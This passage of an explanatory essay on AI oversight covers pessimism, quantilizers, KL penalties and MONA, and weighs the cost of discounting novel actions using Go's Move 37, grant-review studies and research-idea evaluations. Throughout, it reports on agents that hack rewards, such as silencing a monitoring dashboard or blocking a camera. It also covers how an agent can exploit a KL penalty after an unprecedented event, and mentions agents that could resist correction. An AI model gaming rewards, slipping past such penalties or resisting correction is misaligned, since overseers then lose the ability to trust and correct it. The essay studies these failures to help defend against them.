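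In this theory, uncertainty comes from having few records. If the company had 1,000 records of silenced dashboards, each showing +10, the penalty would be close to zero and the score close to 10. The theory also doesn't describe how records accumulate. An agent that avoids unfamiliar actions gathers no evidence about them, so their penalties never shrink. Cohen and Hutter write that the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty, and they gave their pessimistic agent a mentor because it would not explore enough on its own.

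### A rarely tried action that deserved to be avoided

*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (Guo, November 2026) used a simulation to measure how strongly a discount for uncertainty pushes an agent away from unfamiliar actions. Guo trained an agent on fixed records of a task with four actions and of related tasks. The fourth action made up only 3% of the choices in the main task, so a 30-step record contained it about once. Using the same trained model, Guo compared choosing actions by their average estimate with choosing them by that estimate minus 0.75 standard deviations.

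| Steps in the record | Chose the fourth action, no discount | With discount | Gain in true value from the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 49.2% | 23.2% | 0.053 |
| 80 | 29.3% | 13.1% | 0.034 |
| 170 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

The discount helped because the fourth action was bad. Guo built the task so that this action was worth 0.17 to 0.23 less than the others on average. Each action's value also varied with the situation, but the formulas imply that it typically varied by only about 0.03. The fourth action could therefore almost never have been the best, yet the agent still chose it in almost a quarter of situations after the discount.

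The high starting figure probably reflects how the model handled missing data. Its default guess for any action was 0, but the first three actions were worth about −0.25 and the fourth about −0.45. It therefore scored an action with almost no data above the well-known ones. Discounts are especially useful when a model's default guess is too high.

The experiment can't show whether the agent would have kept a good unfamiliar action. The discount depends on how little data there is, not on whether the action is good, so it would also have penalized a rare action that was worth more than the others.

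### Tying the agent to a base policy

An overseer can tie the agent to a base policy, a familiar way of behaving such as how the company's engineers act, instead of discounting what it doesn't know. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer does this. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the base policy's behavior, and picks at random from that. It imitates the base policy when *q* = 1 and becomes an ordinary maximizer as *q* approaches zero.

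Discarding the rest multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/*q*. Therefore, for any kind of harm,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base policy.

If the engineers silence a dashboard in one repair out of 10,000 and *q* is 1%, the agent does so in at most 1% of repairs. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, or that the harm exists. The rate can reach 1%, because all the harmful actions could be among the top-scoring 1%. The limit gets much weaker if the agent applies the rule separately at each step. With *q* = 50%, a sequence of ten actions can become up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it would be from the engineers. If the agent applies the rule once to whole plans, the factor is at most 2.

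The benefit grows slowly as *q* shrinks. If the base policy's scores follow a bell curve, the average score of its top 10% of actions is about 1.75 standard deviations above its overall average, and that of its top 1% is about 2.67. Choosing from the top 1% instead of the top 10% allows ten times as much harm. A quantilizer never takes an action that the base policy would never take, so it is best thought of as an imitator of the base policy's higher-scoring actions.

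Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty. They subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's behavior and the base policy from the agent's reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes the result:

agent's probability of an action ∝ base policy's probability × exp(score/β).

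In effect, each action gets a penalty of β × log(1/p), where p is how often the engineers take that action. Suppose they re-index 99% of the time and try the new configuration 1% of the time. The agent then becomes more likely to choose the new configuration than to re-index once the configuration's advantage exceeds β × log(99), or about 4.6β. The penalty depends on how rarely the engineers take an action, regardless of what the overseer knows about it.

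The next table shows the probability that the trained agent applies the configuration under each rule. It covers an overseer that knows it is unsure about the configuration and one that is confidently wrong, like the five reward models with an average of 9 and a spread of about 0.7.

| Rule | Unsure (average 6, spread 8) | Confidently wrong (average 9, spread 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Discount of one standard deviation | 0% | 100% |
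| Quantilizer, *q* = 10% | 10% | 10% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 2.7% | 35.5% |
| KL penalty, β = 10 | 1.1% | 1.5% |

An uncertainty discount works perfectly in the first case but fails completely in the second. The quantilizer selects the same actions in both, because it uses only the order of the scores. The KL penalty restrains the agent less as an action's score rises, and it sets no fixed limit on how many times more often than the engineers the agent can take that action. If the engineers would take some action once in a million repairs, but the overseer mistakenly scores it 20 points above everything else, an agent with β = 1 takes it 99.8% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 10% takes it at most once in 100,000 repairs.

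Farquhar and colleagues criticize both methods. They argue that the divergence in a KL penalty isn't directly connected to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is. They also consider it hard to choose the right strength for the penalty, particularly if the overseer can't tell when reward hacking is happening, and they have similar doubts about choosing *q* and the base policy for a quantilizer.

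### When the base policy is itself a guess

So far the base policy has been the engineers themselves. In practice it is usually a model that predicts what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL penalty toward such a model may do little to prevent the agent from doing things those people would never do.

Consider three equally plausible models of how an engineer behaves on an unusual database.

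| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-index | 90% | 94% | 97% | 93.7% | 90% |
| New configuration | 6% | 4% | 3% | 4.3% | 3% |
| Silence the dashboard | 4% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Suppose model 3 is right, so the engineer would never silence the dashboard. A careful predictor averages the models and gives that action a probability of 2%, because it has too little evidence to rule it out. An agent that always silences the dashboard has a divergence of log(1/0.02), or about 3.9, from the predictor, but an infinite divergence from the real engineer. Penalizing divergence from the predictor therefore lets the agent take, with only a small penalty, an action that penalizing divergence from the engineer would have forbidden.

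Cohen and colleagues prove that this gets worse in situations without precedent. They study an idealized predictor that considers every possible program for the person's behavior and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. One program follows the person's known habits until an event that has never happened before, such as the company's first database on a new kind of disk, and then maximizes the agent's reward. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, this program has about a millionth of the weight of the one that always follows those habits. Past records can't lower its relative weight, because both programs make the same predictions until the event.

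After the event, the agent can behave as this program predicts. It incurs a penalty of about 20 bits (14 nats, the usual unit for KL penalties) only once, however long it goes on maximizing reward. More training data helps only by using up simple unprecedented events, which Cohen and colleagues prove run out extraordinarily slowly. They give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

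The safety proof by Cohen and Hutter relies on a similar untested hypothesis, which makes their agent more cautious because it plans for the worst case. The agent here seeks the most reward, so the hypothesis leaves it freer to act.

The team also trained a language model to see whether anything like this happens in practice. The agent played a teacher talking to a student and earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. The open model Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. The team limited the agent's total divergence from the base policy over a conversation instead of penalizing it, because under an ordinary penalty the agent either found a high-reward strategy and then ignored the penalty, or never learned much.

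With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and after the first few silences the base model gave more silence a high probability, so continuing used very little of the limit. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. That limit still allows behavior about 22,000 times rarer under the base policy, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain such a silent teacher. An AI judge preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

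A silent teacher is a mild failure, and the researchers say that their models were too weak to test the theorem. But the experiment shows how an agent can use up all its permitted divergence on one switch to a simple, unusual habit. A low average divergence per word doesn't prevent this, because a long conversation leaves more words to follow the switch.

To remedy this, Cohen and colleagues make the imitator pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives it, as in the last column of the table. These probabilities add up to 93%, and the agent asks for help with the remaining 7% probability. Silencing the dashboard now has a probability of zero, so no finite allowance permits it. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the real person. Nobody yet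 knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method limits how far an agent can exceed human ability, and describe their aim as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

### Judges who prefer the typical

Overseers may unintentionally push an agent toward familiar behavior. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which human annotators tended to favor answers to which an untrained language model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. The paper points out that a reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would keep the bias, and that collecting more ratings wouldn't remove it.

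*OffsetBias* (2024) found that on subjects such as idioms and well-known facts, AI judges favored familiar text over answers that followed the instructions precisely. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that models that seem to prefer their own writing actually prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself found that the later stages of training make a model's writing more predictable but hardly change what it prefers as a judge. Developers therefore probably can't remove the bias just by using a judge from an earlier stage of training.

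Even a slight preference can have a large effect once training acts on it. Take two equally good answers that the base policy gives 60% and 40% of the time. Let the judge add 0.4 times the logarithm of an answer's probability to its score, which puts the common answer ahead by only 0.16 points. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, the formula for the trained policy raises each probability to the power 1 + 0.4/0.1 = 5. The common answer's share becomes

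0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 88%.

The agent ends up more typical than the base policy it started from, despite the penalty meant to keep it close to that policy.

Trained models do give less varied answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes work that traced the narrowing to training on preferences, while training on example answers preserved variety. After training, a model's answers all meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set designed to catch common misconceptions. Some of that narrowing may be an improvement, since many of these questions have one right answer. Not all training narrows a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* reports that training on examples can leave them either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

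Judges also have some reason to distrust unusual text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* notes that making a model's output more random increases incoherence more than novelty. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the most typical answer was often more likely to be right than the one a reward model preferred. But these studies concern finished answers, and a judge might treat proposed actions differently.

If the same taste does affect forecasts, it acts as an extra discount on unfamiliar actions, and this discount doesn't shrink as the overseer learns more. An overseer that also subtracts a margin for uncertainty would penalize unfamiliarity twice. With a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, the new configuration scores 5.2 and narrowly beats re-indexing. If the overseer's dislike of the unfamiliar has already lowered its estimate by half a point, the score falls to 4.7, and the agent goes back to copying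 the overseer.

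## How much useful novelty is lost?

Marking down unfamiliar actions loses useful novelty only if some of them would have turned out well. In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made such a move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Experts at first took move 37 for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant, and AlphaGo won the game. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, for MONA to produce such a move, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

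### Would an overseer have approved of Move 37?

Filan, who follows computer Go, spent two hours looking into the move before he interviewed Lindner, and decided that it was a weaker example than it seemed. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played it. When he came back, he thought hard about his reply and didn't act as if AlphaGo had made a mistake. The commentators called the move unusual, but Filan thought they more or less understood it once they saw it. He guessed that a 5-dan amateur, a strong player well below professional level, would not have rated it highly, while a top professional might have.

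However, MONA trains the agent toward whichever action scores highest, so the overseer has to rate a novel move above the alternatives, not just take it seriously. Suppose a professional estimates a 50% chance of winning with the ordinary move and 49% with Move 37, whose true chance is 54%. The agent then learns the ordinary move. Filan accepted that the people watching didn't see why Move 37 was the best choice and stayed somewhat skeptical. Lindner suggested that a team of experts could debate the move at length, which might raise their estimate above 50%. If the overseer also discounts for uncertainty, the estimate has to exceed 50% by more than the discount.

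Filan found better examples of baffling moves in the opening, where Go programs have overturned much of what people thought they knew. A program's move looks bad because there seems to be an obvious way to punish it. When a person tries that, the program answers with something the person hadn't considered. After a few tries, the person realizes that the punishment wasn't so good and the original move was better than it looked. Filan said that looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to see this, in a game that typically lasts 200.

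In Go, an overseer that works out the next ten moves alone will probably miss the surprising replies that make the agent's first move good. If the overseer lets the agent play those ten moves, it will see the replies, but the score will then depend on what the agent does later. That dependence is harmless in Go, but in a database repair the ten steps could include a hack.

Lindner agreed that an agent trained on human judgments would miss some exceptional moves, but he thought it could still become significantly superhuman because people are much better at evaluating moves than at inventing them. Small improvements could add up to a large advantage without any brilliant moves. Suppose the overseer would win 50% of games against some opponent, and each of the agent's moves gives, on average, a chance of winning 0.3 percentage points higher than the move the overseer would have played. Over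 the about 100 moves the agent makes in a 200-move game, these gains add up to 30 points, so the agent wins 80% of the time.

For this to happen, the overseer has to notice differences of 0.3 points. If its estimates are typically off by 3 points, the highest-scoring move will often be one it has overrated, and much of the gain will disappear. So Lindner's argument holds only if judging is easier than inventing by a wide enough margin, and nobody can settle that by reasoning alone.

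### An experiment for Go

Filan proposed a direct test in which a program like AlphaGo would learn from a 5-dan amateur's judgment instead of the results of games. For each position, it would receive an estimate of how good that position is for a player of the amateur's strength. The agent would maximize this estimate one move at a time, and the researcher would measure how much stronger than the amateur it became. An existing Go program of about that strength could supply the estimates, so no people would have to take part. In another version, the overseer could also look some moves ahead.

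Lindner called it a great proposal. He pointed out that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist and that training such systems is no longer very hard, though Filan noted that it still takes a lot of computing power. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published results from such a test.

Go would be a good setting for measuring this loss because the true reward is known. A researcher could train one program on foresight-based rewards and another on the results of games, then measure how much weaker the first is. The researcher could also measure how much further pessimism weakens play by having several amateur-level programs score each move and subtracting a margin when they disagree. The test would measure only the strength lost to foresight-based rewards, not their benefit, since winning at Go leaves no reward hacking to prevent. It might also underestimate the loss, because a 5-dan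 amateur has learned from thousands of finished games, while an overseer judging an untried database configuration may never have seen anything like it.

### The learned overseer in the camera game

Heath's result in the camera game is the closest thing so far to a measurement of this loss. The agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time with exact foresight but only 11.9% of the time with the best learned overseer. It did not hack in either case.

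Heath built the learned overseer from two simple classifiers trained on 512 examples. One estimated the chance that a move would lead to the intended behavior, and the other the chance that it would lead to a hack. The score was the first estimate minus the second. Somebody had already labeled which behavior was a hack, an advantage that real overseers often lack.

The drop has two obvious explanations. The overseer may have given good moves low scores because it couldn't tell where they led, in which case more training would only make the agent better at avoiding them. Or the agent may not have learned the game yet. Each game lasts up to 50 moves, so Heath's 1,536 training steps amount to about 31 full-length games, compared with at least 20,000 games for the million steps in the original work. An agent would probably play badly after 31 games whoever was scoring it.

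The agent's average true return, −0.363, is consistent with aimless wandering. Each move loses 0.01, so an agent that runs out of time loses 0.50. If it ran out of time in 88.1% of games and pushed in one box in the rest, it would average between −0.33 and −0.38, depending on how long the successful games took. But either too little training or a useless overseer would produce this wandering. Heath also raises the second possibility, suggesting that the classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent behavior.

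The absence of hacking is just as hard to interpret. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes takes longer than pushing in one, so an agent that seldom manages to push in one box would hardly ever complete the longer sequence, even if the overseer rewarded it.

A fairer comparison would train an agent with exact foresight for the same 1,536 steps. If it also behaved as intended about 12% of the time, the short training would explain the low rate, and if it came close to 99.9%, the overseer would. Training each agent several times would help, because most of Heath's configurations ran only once. Even then, the comparison would provide little evidence about novelty. The intended route in the camera game is an ordinary one that any overseer would recognize, so an agent that misses it has lost competence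 rather than the ability to find a novel strategy like Move 37.

### How experts score unfamiliar proposals

Committees that award research grants also have to score plans before anyone knows the results. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment they ran in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They collected 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases and recruited 142 accomplished researchers to score them. Each researcher received 15 randomly chosen proposals, without the applicants' names, and rated the likely impact of each from 1 to 10.

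The team had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords. They then scored a proposal's novelty as the fraction of its possible keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty. The most novel fifth scored lower and accounts for most of the overall penalty. A straight line through the data falls by 2.67 points from the least to the most novel proposal, slightly more than the standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). The line is only a rough summary, because the scores first rise and then fall.

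The evaluators gave the novel proposals lower scores on average but disagreed about them no more than about the ordinary ones. An overseer that used disagreement among people to detect unusual proposals would therefore have missed these.

Choosing evaluators who knew the subject better didn't help either. Boudreau and colleagues found that researchers whose work was closest to a proposal gave it about 1 point less than those whose work was furthest away, perhaps because they noticed more of its flaws. Evaluators penalized novelty about equally however close their work was to the proposal. Averaging more opinions wouldn't remove a penalty that most evaluators share, so Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching evaluators about their own limits and giving them an objective measure of how novel each proposal is.

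The committee may not have lost anything useful by rejecting the novel proposals, because those proposals may have deserved their low scores. The team could assign evaluators at random, but they couldn't assign novelty at random. They controlled for topic, length and the applicant's publication record, but couldn't rule out that highly novel proposals are worse on average. They also had no later results to compare with the scores.

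The penalty may also be smaller for an agent's steps, because most are much less ambitious than a research proposal and these evaluators liked a little novelty. But training can greatly amplify even a small, consistent penalty.

AI overseers may judge novelty differently from human ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI-written reviews of scientific papers focused too much on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than expert reviewers did. An overseer like that might not penalize an action for being new, but it might also fail to see why the novelty made the action valuable.

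### Ratings before and after the work

Reviewers sometimes overrate unfamiliar ideas. In an earlier study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, experts on language technology rated research ideas without knowing who had written them. They judged the AI-written ideas more novel than those of human experts and expected them to work better. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) checked these forecasts by having researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, 24 from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper, and other experts reviewed the results blind. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

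| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They ended up slightly lower, but there were so few projects that this difference could be due to chance. An overseer that had rewarded ideas by their expected effectiveness would have trained an agent to prefer the AI ideas by almost 1.2 points, for no benefit. Discounting the AI ideas by 1.2 points would have removed that preference and lost nothing on average.

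Part of the problem was that reviewers often assumed, before the work began, that the method would succeed. One wrote that the outcome was hard to predict, but that the project would make a solid paper if the experiments went well. In the database example, this is like giving the new configuration a score of 10, its value if it works, instead of 6, its average value. Once reviewers could see the experiments, they noticed problems they had overlooked, such as missing comparisons and high computing requirements. Changes made to the projects during the work explain little of the fall. For six AI ideas, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money, but leaving these projects out didn't alter the conclusions.

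These results bear on Lindner's claim that judging is easier than inventing, because his example was a supervisor reading research proposals. If a supervisor can recognize good proposals, the ones they rate highly should tend to succeed. Si and colleagues found that effectiveness ratings made before and after the work correlated at only 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. Excitement ratings for the AI ideas correlated at −0.32, so the ideas reviewers found most exciting beforehand tended to get lower excitement ratings afterward than the other AI ideas.

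A correlation can be turned into an estimate of how much an overseer loses. Suppose an agent offers many proposals, and both the overseer's forecasts and the real values follow bell curves with a correlation of *r*. If the overseer picks the proposal with the highest forecast, then on average

gain over a typical proposal = *r* × the gain of a perfect judge.

With 100 proposals, a perfect judge gains about 2.5 standard deviations. An overseer with an *r* of 0.17 gains about 0.43, missing 83% of the possible gain. But this correlation was estimated from only 24 ideas, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. At 0.54, the overseer would gain about 1.35 standard deviations. Lindner could then be right that the agent would improve a great deal, even though the overseer would still miss almost half of the possible gain.

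A 100-hour project is a very large step, and overseers should be able to forecast shorter projects better. Lindner suggested to Filan that an agent might work for an hour instead of a day before the overseer judged its approach. The ideas in the study were also all about prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current systems, so the low final ratings of its ideas are weak evidence about the ideas a model would have now. The reviewers' difficulty in telling which ideas would work is more likely to persist with newer models, because the reviewers were people. Training could make this harder if it optimized ideas to impress the reviewers, which nobody had done in the study.

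### Can overseers catch up?

People can learn to understand moves that once baffled them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. Their analysis suggested that AlphaZero encoded some knowledge beyond what humans already had. They taught the concepts to four top grandmasters using example positions, and all four got better at solving such positions. Go players have also revised their ideas about openings after studying programs' moves.

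So the loss from rejecting unfamiliar actions doesn't have to be permanent, because an overseer that has learned why a strange action works can give it a high score the next time. But the four grandmasters were already among the best players in the world, and solving positions chosen to illustrate a concept is easier than recognizing when it applies during a game. Schut and colleagues didn't test whether the grandmasters could score AlphaZero's moves accurately.

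Grandmasters could learn these concepts from AlphaZero because it had trained on wins and losses. An agent trained only on the grandmasters' approval might never have discovered them. Developers who train agents on approval therefore need another source of discoveries if they want overseers to catch up. They could, for example, train a separate agent on outcomes where the reward is reliable, study what it finds, and teach that to the overseers.

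If the reward is unreliable, the overseers may learn the wrong lesson, as they would from a run of quiet dashboards.

Whether the loss shrinks over time depends on how fast the rate of discovery grows. Suppose agents find ten useful methods a year, and each year the overseers learn to recognize half of the ones they don't yet understand. The backlog settles at about ten methods, which is 10% of all discoveries after ten years and 5% after twenty. If agents instead find twice as many methods each year as the year before, the backlog also doubles each year, and the overseers keep missing about a third of the total. This second case resembles Christiano's worry that agents will keep finding new actions that work for increasingly complicated reasons.

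### When the loss is worth accepting

MONA keeps agents from learning strategies that nobody can understand, whether excellent or harmful. According to Farquhar and colleagues, whether the benefit lost outweighs the harm avoided depends on how much good and how much harm such strategies can do, and how likely training is to find each kind.

The database example shows how these factors combine. Suppose the agent keeps proposing actions that no engineer can explain. Some resemble the odd memory limit and are worth 8, a gain of 3 over re-indexing. Others silence the dashboard and are worth −10, a loss of 15. If *h* is the share of these proposals that are hacks, rejecting all of them is the better choice when

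15*h* > 3(1 − *h*),

which means when *h* is more than one in six. If a hack would cost 1,000 points instead of 15, rejecting them all is better once *h* exceeds about 0.3%. The relevant share is the one among actions that training actually finds. Very few sequences of moves in the camera game are hacks, yet ordinary training ended with the agent hacking 91.5% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable when measured outcomes are unreliable and people don't trust their own ability to check the agent's steps. For the systems of January 2025, they recommended trying more monitoring first, except for safety properties where the monitor might miss some disguised failures and the developer would find even a low rate of them unacceptable. They say that training against a weak monitor leaves the bad behavior the monitor can't detect, just as a weak antibiotic leaves resistant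 bacteria.

They expect the balance to change as agents become more capable, especially if models become able to copy themselves. Developers should then assume that they will fail to detect some important hacks or be unable to correct them, perhaps because the agents resist correction. They argue that MONA may be necessary at that point, though it won't be sufficient. The two months of undetected hacking by OpenAI models in 2026 suggest that developers already fail to detect some important hacks.

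The loss may also be smaller than a comparison of rewards suggests. In the coding experiment, part of the reward lost under MONA came only from hacking. Lindner told Filan that MONA also seemed to help agents explore. An agent that gets credit for a good first step takes that step more often, and so spends more of its training in promising situations. Lindner hopes MONA can produce agents good enough to do things like automate alignment research, without much of the risk, though he doesn't claim it can match what ordinary training might achieve with an accurate reward or with luck.
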